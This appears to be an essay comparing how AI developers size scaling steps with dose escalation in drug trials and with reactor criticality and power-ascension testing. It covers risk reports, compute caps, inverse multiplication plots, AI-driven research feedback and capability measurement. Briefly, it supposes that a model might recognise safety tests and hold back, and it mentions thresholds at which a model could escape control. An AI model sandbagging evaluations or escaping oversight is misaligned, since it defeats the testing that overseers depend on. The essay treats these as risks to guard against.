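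The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include the multiple. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain publicly how the new model changes the analysis. The policy gives no number for "significantly". For internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any used for large-scale autonomous research, Anthropic must publish this explanation within 30 days of deciding that the model falls into this category. Version 3.0 also dropped the company's earlier commitment, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

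A fixed reporting period is easier to follow than a measure of effective compute, but it allows larger steps when progress speeds up. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If effective compute had been growing sixteenfold a year, a six-month period would have allowed a fourfold increase. At twice that pace, the same six months would allow a full year's growth, or sixteenfold, so the largest steps would come just when AI was speeding up its own development.

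### Predicting capability before a run

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme that relies on the developer's forecasts. A company that plans to train a model on more than 10^26 operations must first apply to a regulator, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. In the application, the company specifies the design, the data and the number of operations in each stage of training. It also predicts how the model will score on standard tests at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction. The regulator examines the reasons for the predictions and uses them to decide what security and safety measures the company needs before training starts.

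During the run, the company tests the model at each checkpoint. If a score falls outside its predicted range, the company has to revise its later predictions. If the new predictions are much higher, it needs stronger safeguards, and in extreme cases the regulator can halt training. The example given of an extreme case is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through its run and is expected to improve much more.

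The company therefore has reasons to forecast accurately. It pays for unnecessary precautions if its forecast is too high, and risks a pause or closer scrutiny if its forecast is too low. This regulator would react to surprises, which appear sooner than the injuries a dose-finding committee reacts to. The penalties would also discourage overconfident forecasts like the one behind the twelvefold jump recommended in the leukaemia trial.

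The tolerance range is the weak point, because *Certified Safe* would accept wide ranges for particularly novel models, which are the most likely to surprise people. A company could also correctly predict its scores on general tests and miss a dangerous ability that those tests don't cover. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that forecasts from scaling laws may miss abilities that emerge suddenly, and that companies might report false results.

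### A fixed multiple or a capped risk

Drug investigators can follow a rule such as 3+3 or fit a model to all their data, and an AI developer could copy either approach. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. Its last three models completed 2, 5 and 12 percent of the tasks, and each used four times the effective compute of the one before. The log-odds of these scores (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures) are −3.9, −2.9 and −2.0, and the log-odds of 50 percent are 0. The log-odds have risen by about one at each step, so if the trend continues, the next two models will score about 27 and 50 percent. The developer would then reach the threshold at about sixteen times its present effective compute.

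Under a rule-based version, the developer takes another fourfold step whatever the curve looks like. Under a model-based version, it treats the distance to the threshold as uncertain and limits the chance of passing it, as investigators do in EWOC trials. Suppose it describes its uncertainty by a bell curve centred on d fourfold steps, with a standard deviation of s steps. The largest increase it may then make is

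multiple = 4^(d − z × s)

where z depends on the limit it has set: 0.67 for a 25 percent chance of overshooting, 1.64 for 5 percent and 2.33 for 1 percent. With d = 2, the results are as follows.

| Highest acceptable chance of overshooting | Largest step if s = 0.5 | Largest step if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 times | 6.3 times |
| 5% | 5.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 3.2 times | No step |

If the standard deviation is one step, there is about a two-thirds chance that the threshold lies between 4 and 64 times the present level. The developer then can't take any step under the 1 percent limit, because there is already a 2 percent chance that the present model has passed the threshold without the testers noticing.

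The fixed rule sets a fourfold step whether s is 0.5 or 1, although the chance of overshooting is 2 percent in the first case and 16 percent in the second. The model-based version allows smaller steps when the developer knows less. This is an advantage only if the developer has an honest estimate of s, and the developer's past runs provide almost no basis for one.

### Why the statistics of drug trials do not transfer

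The patients in a cohort have different bodies, so each result adds information about how people in general respond to the dose. If one patient in three has a DLT, the other two may be fine. A training run produces one model. The developer can run a thousand copies of it, but they all have the same weights and so share any hidden flaw.

Many tests of one model still say a lot about that model. This is useful, because it is the same model that customers will use, whereas a drug company has to generalise from the people in its trial to strangers. But a decision about the next step depends on how models at a given level of training behave, and for that purpose the copies count for very little. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

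n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0.5, a thousand tests of one model are worth about two independent ones. The bounds that investigators can calculate for small cohorts assume that r is zero.

Developers also have few past runs to learn from. *Certified Safe* estimates that leading developers release a new generation every one to two years, so a company may have only three or four large models to fit a curve to. In the hacking example, fitting the height and slope of a straight line to three models leaves one spare observation for estimating how widely models scatter around it. The usual correction for so little data raises z for a 5 percent limit from 1.64 to 6.3. With s = 0.5, the permitted multiple is then 4^(2 − 3.2), or about 0.2, so the developer may not take any step. It could continue only by accepting a much higher risk or by assuming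 something that its data do not show.

Smaller models are cheaper and can provide more data points. Pythia, a set of 16 public language models, includes 154 checkpoints of each, or nearly 2,500 in all. But checkpoints from one run are not independent, much like repeated blood samples from one patient, and researchers can learn little from small models about abilities that appear only in large ones. Developers also change the data, the architecture and the amount of RL between generations, so a curve through their past models is like one through patients who each took a slightly different drug.

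A step in AI scaling is also harder to repeat than a dose in a drug trial. After an ambiguous result, a trial committee can give the same dose to three more patients. A developer would have to train a second model of the same size, and the largest training runs already cost over 100 million dollars in 2024. The developer can test the existing model for longer instead, but that doesn't produce a second independent result.

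Finally, the limits come from medicine. An EWOC trial can accept a 25 percent chance that a dose is above the maximum tolerated dose because the dose endangers a few consenting patients, whose doctors can usually treat the side effects. Nobody has justified a similar figure for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. An appropriate figure would be much smaller, and smaller figures are harder to support with the data.

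### Whether coarse steps are worth taking

Some people doubt that anyone can set steps. After Amodei's September essay, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. He still prefers pacing to a pause.

Anthropic's experience supports the first half of that view. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the study ended. A developer that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold probably can't calculate how many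 fourfold steps away the threshold is.

That is a good argument against the model-based version and against any claim that four is the right number. It is a weaker argument against limiting the step, because imprecise tests can still catch a danger earlier if developers run them more often. Suppose a developer plans to raise effective compute 64-fold, the model becomes dangerous before the first fourfold increase is complete, and each round of tests has an independent, even chance of detecting the danger. A developer who tests only at the end can't detect it until compute has risen the full 64-fold. One who tests after every fourfold step has a three in four chance of detecting it by the time compute has risen sixteenfold.

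That calculation assumes that each round of tests has an independent chance of catching a problem. If the tests share a blind spot, for example because the model recognises them and holds back, the second round will probably miss what the first one missed, and extra stops will cause delay without adding much safety. A limit on raw compute would still hold in that case, since a regulator can check it without trusting any test, much like the FDA's limits on dose increases in the EWOC trial. But under a compute limit alone, AI developers could still take large steps through better methods, different RL tasks or longer reasoning.

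## Inverse multiplication plots and the prediction of AI thresholds

Reactor crews can forecast criticality while the chain reaction is still dying away. As they add fuel or withdraw control rods, they count neutrons and plot the inverse of the count rate, which falls to zero at criticality. These forecasts can be badly wrong, so crews also limit the size of each step. AI developers have no equivalent plot, though their models now help build the next ones, a feedback loop that resembles a chain reaction.

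### Why the inverse falls to zero

Suppose a small neutron source in the core emits S neutrons in each generation of the reaction. With a multiplication factor k below 1, those neutrons give rise to kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. Once the source has been running for a while, the core holds neutrons from all these generations at once:

N = S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

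The sum in brackets is the subcritical multiplication, M. Multiplying it by k gives the same sum without its first term, so kM = M − 1, and therefore

M = 1/(1 − k)

M is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Because M grows without limit as k approaches 1, the crew can't tell from a graph of M where criticality lies. But 1/M equals 1 − k, which reaches zero at criticality, when k is 1.

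The count rate of a well-placed detector is proportional to N, the number of neutrons in the core. If the detector registers C₀ counts a minute at the start and C counts a minute at a later point, the ratio C₀/C falls in proportion to 1 − k. A plot of this ratio starts at 1 and reaches zero at criticality, and the crew can draw it without knowing the source's strength or the detector's efficiency.

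The neutron population takes time to level off after each step, and after n generations it is still short of its final level by a fraction kⁿ. It takes about 44 generations to come within 1 percent when k is 0.9, about 460 when k is 0.99 and about 4,600 when k is 0.999. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a chapter of a US government training handbook, gives the usual wait after each step as one to two minutes, and longer near criticality. A crew that reads the detector too early gets a low count and overestimates the distance to the threshold.

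### Straight and curved plots

To predict the threshold, the crew draws a straight line through the last two points and extends it to zero. If 1/M fell from y₁ to y₂ as the load rose from x₁ to x₂, the predicted critical load is

x₂ + y₂ × (x₂ − x₁)/(y₁ − y₂)

The table applies this to two invented reactors that receive the same fuel in the same steps.

| Fuel units loaded | 1/M, reactor A | Predicted critical load | 1/M, reactor B | Predicted critical load |
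|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 30 | 0.70 | 100 | 0.95 | 600 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.85 | 220 |
| 70 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.60 | 118 |

Reactor A's plot is straight, so two readings are enough to predict the critical point. Reactor B's plot falls slowly at first and then steeply, and each prediction is much too high.

A crew might add half the predicted remaining distance each time. In reactor A that is safe, since adding half the remaining distance never reaches the threshold. In reactor B, the crew would predict from the second reading that 570 units remain, so they would add 285 and bring the load to 315, far beyond criticality.

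Smaller fractions don't solve the problem. In *Critical and Subcritical Experiments Using the Training Nuclear Reactor*, a laboratory text from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, Zsolnay (2020) tells students to move the control rod by a third or a quarter of the predicted remaining distance. This suits a well-understood training reactor, but in reactor B, adding a quarter of 570 units would still bring the load to about 172.

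A fixed cap prevents this mistake because it doesn't depend on the plot. If the crew may never add more than 20 units at once, a prediction of 600 does no harm, and the next reading at 50 lowers it to 220. Near the threshold, though, the cap alone is not enough. In reactor B, each addition of 20 units has lowered 1/M by two and a half times as much as the one before. If that continues, another 20 units after the last reading would lower it by about 0.63 when only 0.60 remains, and the reactor would go critical just short of 90 units.

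The crew therefore also needs a worst-case estimate of what one unit can do. If the designers calculate that no unit of fuel, wherever it goes, can lower 1/M by more than 0.05, then 11 more units can lower it by at most 0.55, which is less than the remaining 0.60. At that point, the rule of adding a quarter of the predicted remaining distance allows 12 units. The two rules nearly agree close to the threshold but differ widely at the start, when the plot contains the least information.

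### What bends the curve

A detector too close to the source can curve the plot, because it mostly counts neutrons that come straight from the source without causing fission. Suppose it registers 100 counts a minute at the start, 90 directly from the source and 10 from the fuel. When M doubles, the fuel's counts rise to 20 and the total to 110. The crew plots 1/M as 100/110, or 0.91, when the true value is 0.50. If it took 50 units of fuel to double M, the crew would predict criticality at 550 units instead of 100.

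The plot still reaches zero, because neutrons from the fuel eventually far outnumber those from the source, but it gives little warning until late. Zsolnay therefore puts the source and detector on opposite sides of the core, and notes that crews in practice average the readings from several detectors.

The order of loading also affects the shape of the plot. Fuel in the middle of a core generally does more for the chain reaction than fuel at the edge, so the plot steepens towards the end if the crew loads the most effective positions last. If the crew loads them first, the plot flattens instead, and the predictions err on the safe side. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* describes a curve as the usual result. In a textbook example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication*, extrapolating from the first two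 readings puts criticality at 22 inches of control rod withdrawal, while every later pair puts it near 13.

Real reactors have produced both kinds of curve. Bays, Jaradat and colleagues (2024), in *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors*, surveyed the startup of six unusual reactor designs, including SNAP-10A, which Atomics International built to power a spacecraft. In its earlier experiments, the company first loaded a quarter of the calculated critical amount of fuel, then added fuel in steps of three sixteenths of the amount the plot predicted, then in steps of an eighth until the core went critical. A ground-test version still gave the dangerous kind of curve. Bays's (2024) slide presentation of the survey, which has the same title, lists adding too much fuel at once as a possible cause of such curves, along with a poor line of sight between source and detector.

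At Fort St. Vrain, an American gas-cooled reactor, operators plotted 1/M while withdrawing control rods from a fully loaded core and again got the dangerous curve. Most of the neutrons reaching the detectors outside the core came from its outer fuel columns. Some rod positions suppressed power there more than elsewhere, so the detector readings did not represent the core as a whole. In response, the operators restricted how they moved the rods. Without the odd-looking plot, they might have trusted the detectors at much higher power.

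Calculated predictions can also be wrong. Before Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor first went critical in 1998, two independent sets of computer codes predicted that it would need 16 ± 1 columns of fuel. It needed 19. Engineers later traced part of the error to impurities in the graphite and revised the prediction to 18 ± 1. The original prediction was wrong even though fission had been discovered almost sixty years earlier, its theory was complete, and engineers had a dedicated test assembly to check the codes. The crew came to no harm because it replaced graphite blocks with fuel a little at a time and replotted 1/M after each step.

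### Fermi's approach of 2 December 1942

Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago used the method on the first reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and lumps of uranium that they built up layer by layer. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they tracked their progress. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so they needed no other source. Each night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

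A larger pile would give a higher reading, A, even if its materials produced only as many neutrons as they absorbed. In that case, A would rise with the square of the pile's effective radius, R. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A, which would stay constant for such materials but fall to zero as the real pile approached criticality. It fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th and 9.5 at the 54th. Straight lines drawn through pairs of his readings show how the prediction of criticality changed.

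| Readings at layers | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|
| 15 and 19 | 37 |
| 33 and 36 | 51 |
| 47 and 51 | 55 |
| 51 and 54 | 56 |

The early predictions of the critical layer were too low, so the curve erred on the safe side. Fermi's team still put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile well before the critical layer, and removed them only once a day to take a measurement. They stopped at layer 57, one layer past the predicted critical point, with the cadmium suppressing the reaction.

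The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) draws on interviews with those present to describe the next day, 2 December. By mid-morning only one rod was holding the reaction back. At 10:37 Fermi told the physicist George Weil to pull it out until 13 feet remained inside. The neutron count rose, then leveled off at the point on the chart that Fermi had predicted. Weil withdrew the rod another foot, then another six inches, and each time the count climbed and settled. At about 11:35 an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile because the team had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

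In the afternoon they continued in the same way. At 2:50 the count went off the top of the chart, so they changed the scale. At 3:25, by this account, Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and Fermi said that this time the line would keep climbing. (The official time is now 3:36.) He checked the rate of increase several times on a slide rule and found it constant, which meant the reaction was sustaining itself. The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. According to *The First Reactor*, Fermi ordered the emergency rod back in, but according to his own report, an automatic safety device ended the run.

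Fermi predicted each of those levels, so every step tested his theory as well as the pile. If the count had settled at an unexpected level, he would have had reason to stop while the reaction was still subcritical.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

With all the cadmium out, the pile had a k of about 1.0006, and Fermi reported that its power doubled roughly once a minute. He said the pile was easy to control by hand because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. Uranium-235 releases 0.65 percent of its fission neutrons late, according to the handbook chapter *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, and the nuclei that emit them have half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds.

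These late neutrons create a second threshold just above the first. Between k = 1 and about k = 1.0065, the reaction grows only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. Prompt criticality is the point at which the other 99.35 percent can sustain the reaction without them:

k × (1 − 0.0065) = 1, so k = 1.0065

Above prompt criticality, the chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons, and power can multiply thousands of times within a second unless something else, such as fuel heating, reduces the multiplication factor k first.

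Fermi's pile used less than a tenth of the margin between the two thresholds. Engineers call the whole margin a dollar and divide it into cents, and the Budapest students finish their exercise 10 to 12 cents above criticality. The margin depends on the fuel. Plutonium-239 releases only 0.21 percent of its neutrons late, so the same rise in k uses up three times as much of the margin as it does with uranium-235. Crews can pass the first threshold deliberately and safely because they know how far away the second is and have tools fine enough to stop in between.

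### AI research as a chain reaction

An AI developer whose models help with its research has a similar feedback loop. The calculation below is an illustration, and no developer is known to use it. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress, which improves the models enough for them to contribute k further units. Those improve the models again and yield k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, total progress is 1/(1 − k) times what people would have achieved alone, so the models amplify human work but progress still depends on it. If k reaches 1, progress continues without further human work.

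Here M is the factor by which AI speeds up research. If three successive models speed it up 1.1, 1.25 and 1.6 times, the values of 1/M are 0.91, 0.80 and 0.63. A line through the first two values predicts that 1/M will reach zero in about the ninth generation, while a line through the last two predicts zero between the sixth and seventh. The plot's downward curve is dangerous because even the second estimate may be too late.

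The first difficulty is measuring M, because nobody observes how fast the same company would have advanced without AI, and people's impressions are unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 real programming tasks. The 16 programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Models have improved much since then, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about research today. But if experienced people can get the direction of the effect wrong, a company can't calculate 1/M from a staff survey.

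Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to the index, the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. An error shared by those models could therefore shift the level or the trend, much as a badly placed detector bends an inverse multiplication plot.

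The 26 percent figure does not mean that k = 0.26, although the arithmetic looks the same. If AI took over 26 percent of a fixed list of tasks, weighted by the time they take, and did them instantly, the whole list would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. This is a one-time saving, whereas k represents whether the saving produces further improvements in the models. Claude's tasks are also not instant, and some may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

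The two readings also do not determine a forecast. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will pass 50 percent nearly six months after August. If its log-odds rise linearly instead, as they often do when a share approaches a ceiling, it will pass 50 percent in less than two months. Fermi knew which function of his readings should go to zero at the threshold, but Anthropic has no theory for choosing the right curve or for identifying any particular share as the threshold.

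Economists have a more direct way to ask whether software progress could feed itself. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is efficiency and I is cumulative effort, then A = I^r. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that the rate of research is proportional to A. In suitable units,

dI/dt = I^r

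so cumulative effort grows at the proportional rate I^(r − 1). That rate rises with time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. The critical value is 1, as it is for k, but only after AI has taken over the research completely.

Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, based on a mixture of data and judgment. A reactor crew would not withdraw the control rods if their range for k were this wide. Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

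The equation also assumes that more researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and computing power substitute for each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A second version, which accounted for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, put the elasticity close to zero, meaning that extra researchers are of little use without extra computers. Automated research could keep accelerating on existing hardware under the first estimate but would soon stall under the second. Both estimates use the same data but define the computing power that an experiment needs differently.

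The slow parts of AI research, such as long training runs, data centre construction and human review, are roughly analogous to delayed neutrons. They lengthen each generation without making k smaller. If every generation of models is 1.5 times as efficient as the last and takes four months, efficiency rises about 3.4-fold in a year. If each generation takes three months longer, efficiency only doubles. This slowdown is the strongest argument for a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed.

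But the wait for new models slows only the improvements that require a new model. Researchers can also improve the software around an existing model, or give it more time to reason, within days. If those quick improvements were ever enough to sustain progress by themselves, AI research would have reached something like prompt criticality, and a delay on new models would no longer control its speed. Reactor engineers can look up the share of neutrons that arrive late, but nobody has measured the share of AI progress that depends on new models.

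### Abilities that appear abruptly

There is reason to expect a threshold even without feedback. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores.

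Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the tests. More than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two measures, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, many jumps became smooth rises.

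If a model must get all ten steps of a task right and its errors are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A tester who records only completed tasks sees almost no progress until accuracy is already high, like a reactor crew whose detector is beside the neutron source. A tester who scores the individual steps sees the rise much earlier. The jump in completed tasks is still real, because an attacker who needs all ten steps to break into a computer gets nothing from a model that manages seven. The danger may therefore arrive abruptly even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. Task completion is the measure of that danger, although step scores give earlier warning.

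*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) later challenged the claim of smoothness. It found that on some tasks models stay at chance until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. For those tasks, a different scoring method would not have given an earlier warning.

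Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to moving the detector. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they gave models a little extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared in smaller models. By tracking how this shifted with the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability without extra training. Anthropic's original testing rule used the same multiple for its testing interval. But the method works one task at a time and requires the tester to name the ability in advance, whereas neutron measurements reveal an approaching chain reaction whatever the arrangement of fuel.

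### When the instrument runs out of scale

Neutron counters can saturate too, because a counter is briefly unable to register another neutron after each one it detects. Zsolnay gives this dead time as about 17 microseconds for the Budapest equipment. If 10,000 neutrons a second reach a counter with that dead time, it registers about 8,500, and it can never register more than about 59,000 a second. Saturation makes 1/M look larger than it is, so the reactor seems further from criticality than it is. Engineers know the dead time, though, and can correct for it or switch to a less sensitive detector, much as Fermi's team changed the scale of its chart.

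METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached a similar limit in 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its results give little information about how much longer a task it could handle.

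METR can't simply change the scale, because it needs new, longer tasks and skilled people who will spend days or weeks on each to establish how long it takes. Capability may also rise further while they work. Even a perfect time horizon would measure only the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR has no equation for a function of the time horizon that would reach zero when a model could escape control or improve itself without help.

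The fixed cap is the part of the reactor method that needs no such equation, and an AI developer could set one on each increase in effective compute. But the cap in the example of reactor B was safe only because the designers could calculate the most that one unit of fuel might do. AI developers can't yet put an upper limit on what a fourfold rise in effective compute might do, so a cap would give them more chances to notice a threshold but wouldn't guarantee that the next step won't cross it.

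## Plateaus and tests on the way to full reactor power

A power reactor produces almost no heat at first criticality. The crew knows that the chain reaction starts about where the designers predicted, but does not yet know whether the pumps can carry away billions of watts of heat or whether the valves will close against a full flow of steam. They find out by raising the power in steps and testing the plant at each one.

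The standard American description of these steps is Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors. Companies may use another method if they can justify it. NRC staff reviewed the guide in 2023 and planned an update, but they identified no problems with its technical content.

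### Tests below 5 percent power

The crew normally keeps the reactor below 5 percent of full power for the first tests. They measure each control rod group's worth, or how much it lowers k, and check that the rods could shut the reactor down even if the most effective one stuck outside the core. They also measure how k changes as the water warms and map the neutrons across the core. A lopsided map may mean that workers put fuel in the wrong place or that a rod has come loose from its drive.

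The tests are ordered so that the crew checks a safety system while the power is still too low for anyone's safety to depend on it. They can then discover a faulty pump or a slow valve before they might need it to prevent an accident. Bays and colleagues found this principle in past startups, and the NRC also recommends it.

A reactor can reproduce some high-power conditions at low power. The water's temperature rise across the core is proportional to reactor power divided by water flow, so a reactor at 10 percent power and 10 percent flow heats its water by as many degrees as it would at full power and full flow. Bays and colleagues describe tests that use this to show how a reactor responds to disturbances without bringing it near its temperature limits. But at low power the fuel is only slightly hotter than the water and little steam flows through the pipes, so much of the plant's behaviour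 remains untested.

### Plateaus at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent

The NRC recommends major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full power. For pressurized water reactors, the most common type, it recommends hold points at the first three levels at a minimum. The table lists some of the tests in the NRC's guide and the reason each can't be done earlier.

| Power | Examples of tests | What the crew could not have tested lower down |
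|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Loss of the generator and all outside power at once | The plant's response when its own generator stops |
| 25% | Closing times of the steam-line isolation valves | Valves working against a substantial flow of steam |
| 50% | One strong control rod fully inserted while the others stay out | The effect of a misplaced rod on a hot core |
| 75–85% | Control of xenon oscillations, in which power drifts from one part of the core to another | Drifts driven by high neutron levels |
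| 100% | Turbine trip, sudden loss of the whole electrical load, closure of all steam-line isolation valves | Full steam flow and full residual heat |

Fission products keep decaying after a scram and produce residual heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 percent of the reactor's previous power, so the cooling systems have only about a quarter as much heat to remove after a turbine trip from 25 percent power as after one from full power.

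Other measurements are repeated at all four plateaus because the results change with power. The most important is the power coefficient, the change in k for each additional percent of power. Hot uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons than cold uranium-238, which restrains the chain reaction as power rises. The effect depends on the temperature of the fuel as well as the water, and it is not linear, so a value measured at 25 percent power does not reliably predict the value at 100 percent.

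Actual programmes vary a little. At Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, the crew ran more than 40 tests and paused at 30, 50 and 75 percent power, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. In the last test, they abruptly halved the electrical load with the reactor at full power.

### What decides whether to go on

At each plateau, the crew calculates the reactor's actual power from the heat it delivers, recalibrates the neutron detectors to match, and checks for leaks, unexpected radioactivity and vibration. Before raising power again, they reset the automatic shutdown (scram) to trigger at no more than 20 percent above the next level.

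They then have to extrapolate, and the NRC asks them to go as far as the new scram setting. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the hottest stretch of fuel gives off 200 watts per centimetre at 50 percent power, the next plateau is 75 percent, and the scram is set at 90. If heat rises in proportion to power, that stretch will give off 300 watts per centimetre at the plateau, but 360 if something goes wrong and power climbs until the scram stops it. The crew compares the 360 with the fuel's limit. NRC inspectors check that the company has extrapolated in this way, compared the result with the predicted performance, and concluded that continuing is "reasonable and prudent".

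The acceptance criteria are written into the test procedures before the tests begin. Where possible they are numbers with tolerances, and they allow for measurement error. If a result meets them, the plant's management can approve the next power level. If it doesn't, the crew holds or lowers the power while engineers work out whether the plant, the instrument or the prediction is at fault. An automatic scram can still shut the reactor down before they finish.

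The NRC tells companies to predict test results using realistic numbers, not the deliberately pessimistic ones used in accident analyses. An accident analysis might use a control rod drop time of 2.4 seconds when the designers expect 1.6. A measured time of 2.2 seconds would satisfy the accident analysis, but it would show that the designers had misunderstood something about the rods.

When a prediction fails, engineers sometimes change the limit or the calculation instead of the plant. During the rise to power at Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor, the plate supporting the core became much hotter than predicted. After further analysis, engineers raised the temperature limit, as Bays and colleagues recount. At Superphénix, a French sodium-cooled reactor, the control rods had much less worth than the design called for, and engineers adjusted their calculations to fit the measurements.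 Both decisions may have been sound, since engineers can calculate what temperature a plate will withstand. Still, raising a limit after a reading has passed it resembles reclassifying a patient's side effect so that the dose can go up, and it deserves the same suspicion.

Plateau tests are informative because reactor designers predict the results beforehand, and the same applies to tests of AI models. A capability threshold works like a safety limit, so a score below it shows only that the developer has not yet reached the danger. Suppose a developer expected a new model to complete 4 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and it completed 12 percent. The model would still be far below a threshold of 50 percent, but the developer would have learned that its explanation of how this ability grows is wrong, and would have good reason not to take the next step until it had a better one. *Certified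 Safe* proposes forecasts of this kind, though AI developers have nothing like reactor physics to base them on.

### Why each hold lasts as long as it does

The NRC wants tests to last long enough for equipment to reach its normal temperatures and pressures, and for early failures from defects or bad installation to appear. Metal and water usually settle within hours. The slowest change in the core is often the build-up of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons extremely well.

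Only about 5 percent of it comes directly from fission. The other 95 percent comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.57 hours, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993). Xenon-135 then disappears in two ways, by its own decay, with a half-life of 9.10 hours, and by absorbing neutrons, which turns it into a harmless isotope. If P is power as a fraction of full power, I the amount of iodine, X the amount of xenon and t the time in hours, then in suitable units

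dI/dt = 0.95P − 0.1055 I

dX/dt = 0.05P + 0.1055 I − (0.0762 + 0.2286P) X

The numbers 0.1055 and 0.0762 are ln 2 divided by the two half-lives. The 0.2286 comes from assuming that, at full power, neutrons destroy xenon three times as fast as it decays.

When the crew doubles the power from 50 to 100 percent, neutrons immediately destroy xenon twice as fast, but the iodine that decays into xenon takes hours to build up. The amount of xenon therefore falls before it rises.

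| Hours after the rise from 50% to 100% power | Xenon, as a share of its final level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 12 | 81% |
| 24 | 94% |
| 41 | 99% |

This agrees with the Department of Energy's *Xenon-135 Response to Reactor Power Changes* (1993), which gives 40 to 50 hours to reach equilibrium. After a cut in power, xenon instead climbs for seven or eight hours and takes 50 to 60 hours to settle, according to the Department of Energy. This build-up contributed to the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

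In a typical water-cooled reactor, xenon at full power lowers k by about 0.03. The fall in xenon over the first four hours would thus raise k by nearly 0.004, so the crew has to cancel it with control rods or with boron, another absorber, dissolved in the water. A power coefficient measured during those hours would include the effect of the changing xenon. An NRC inspection procedure (1980) therefore calls for steady temperatures, rod positions and boron levels during the test.

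A crew that checked the xenon only at the start and after 12 hours would conclude that the power step had changed nothing. Crews avoid this mistake because they know the half-lives involved and can calculate how long to wait.

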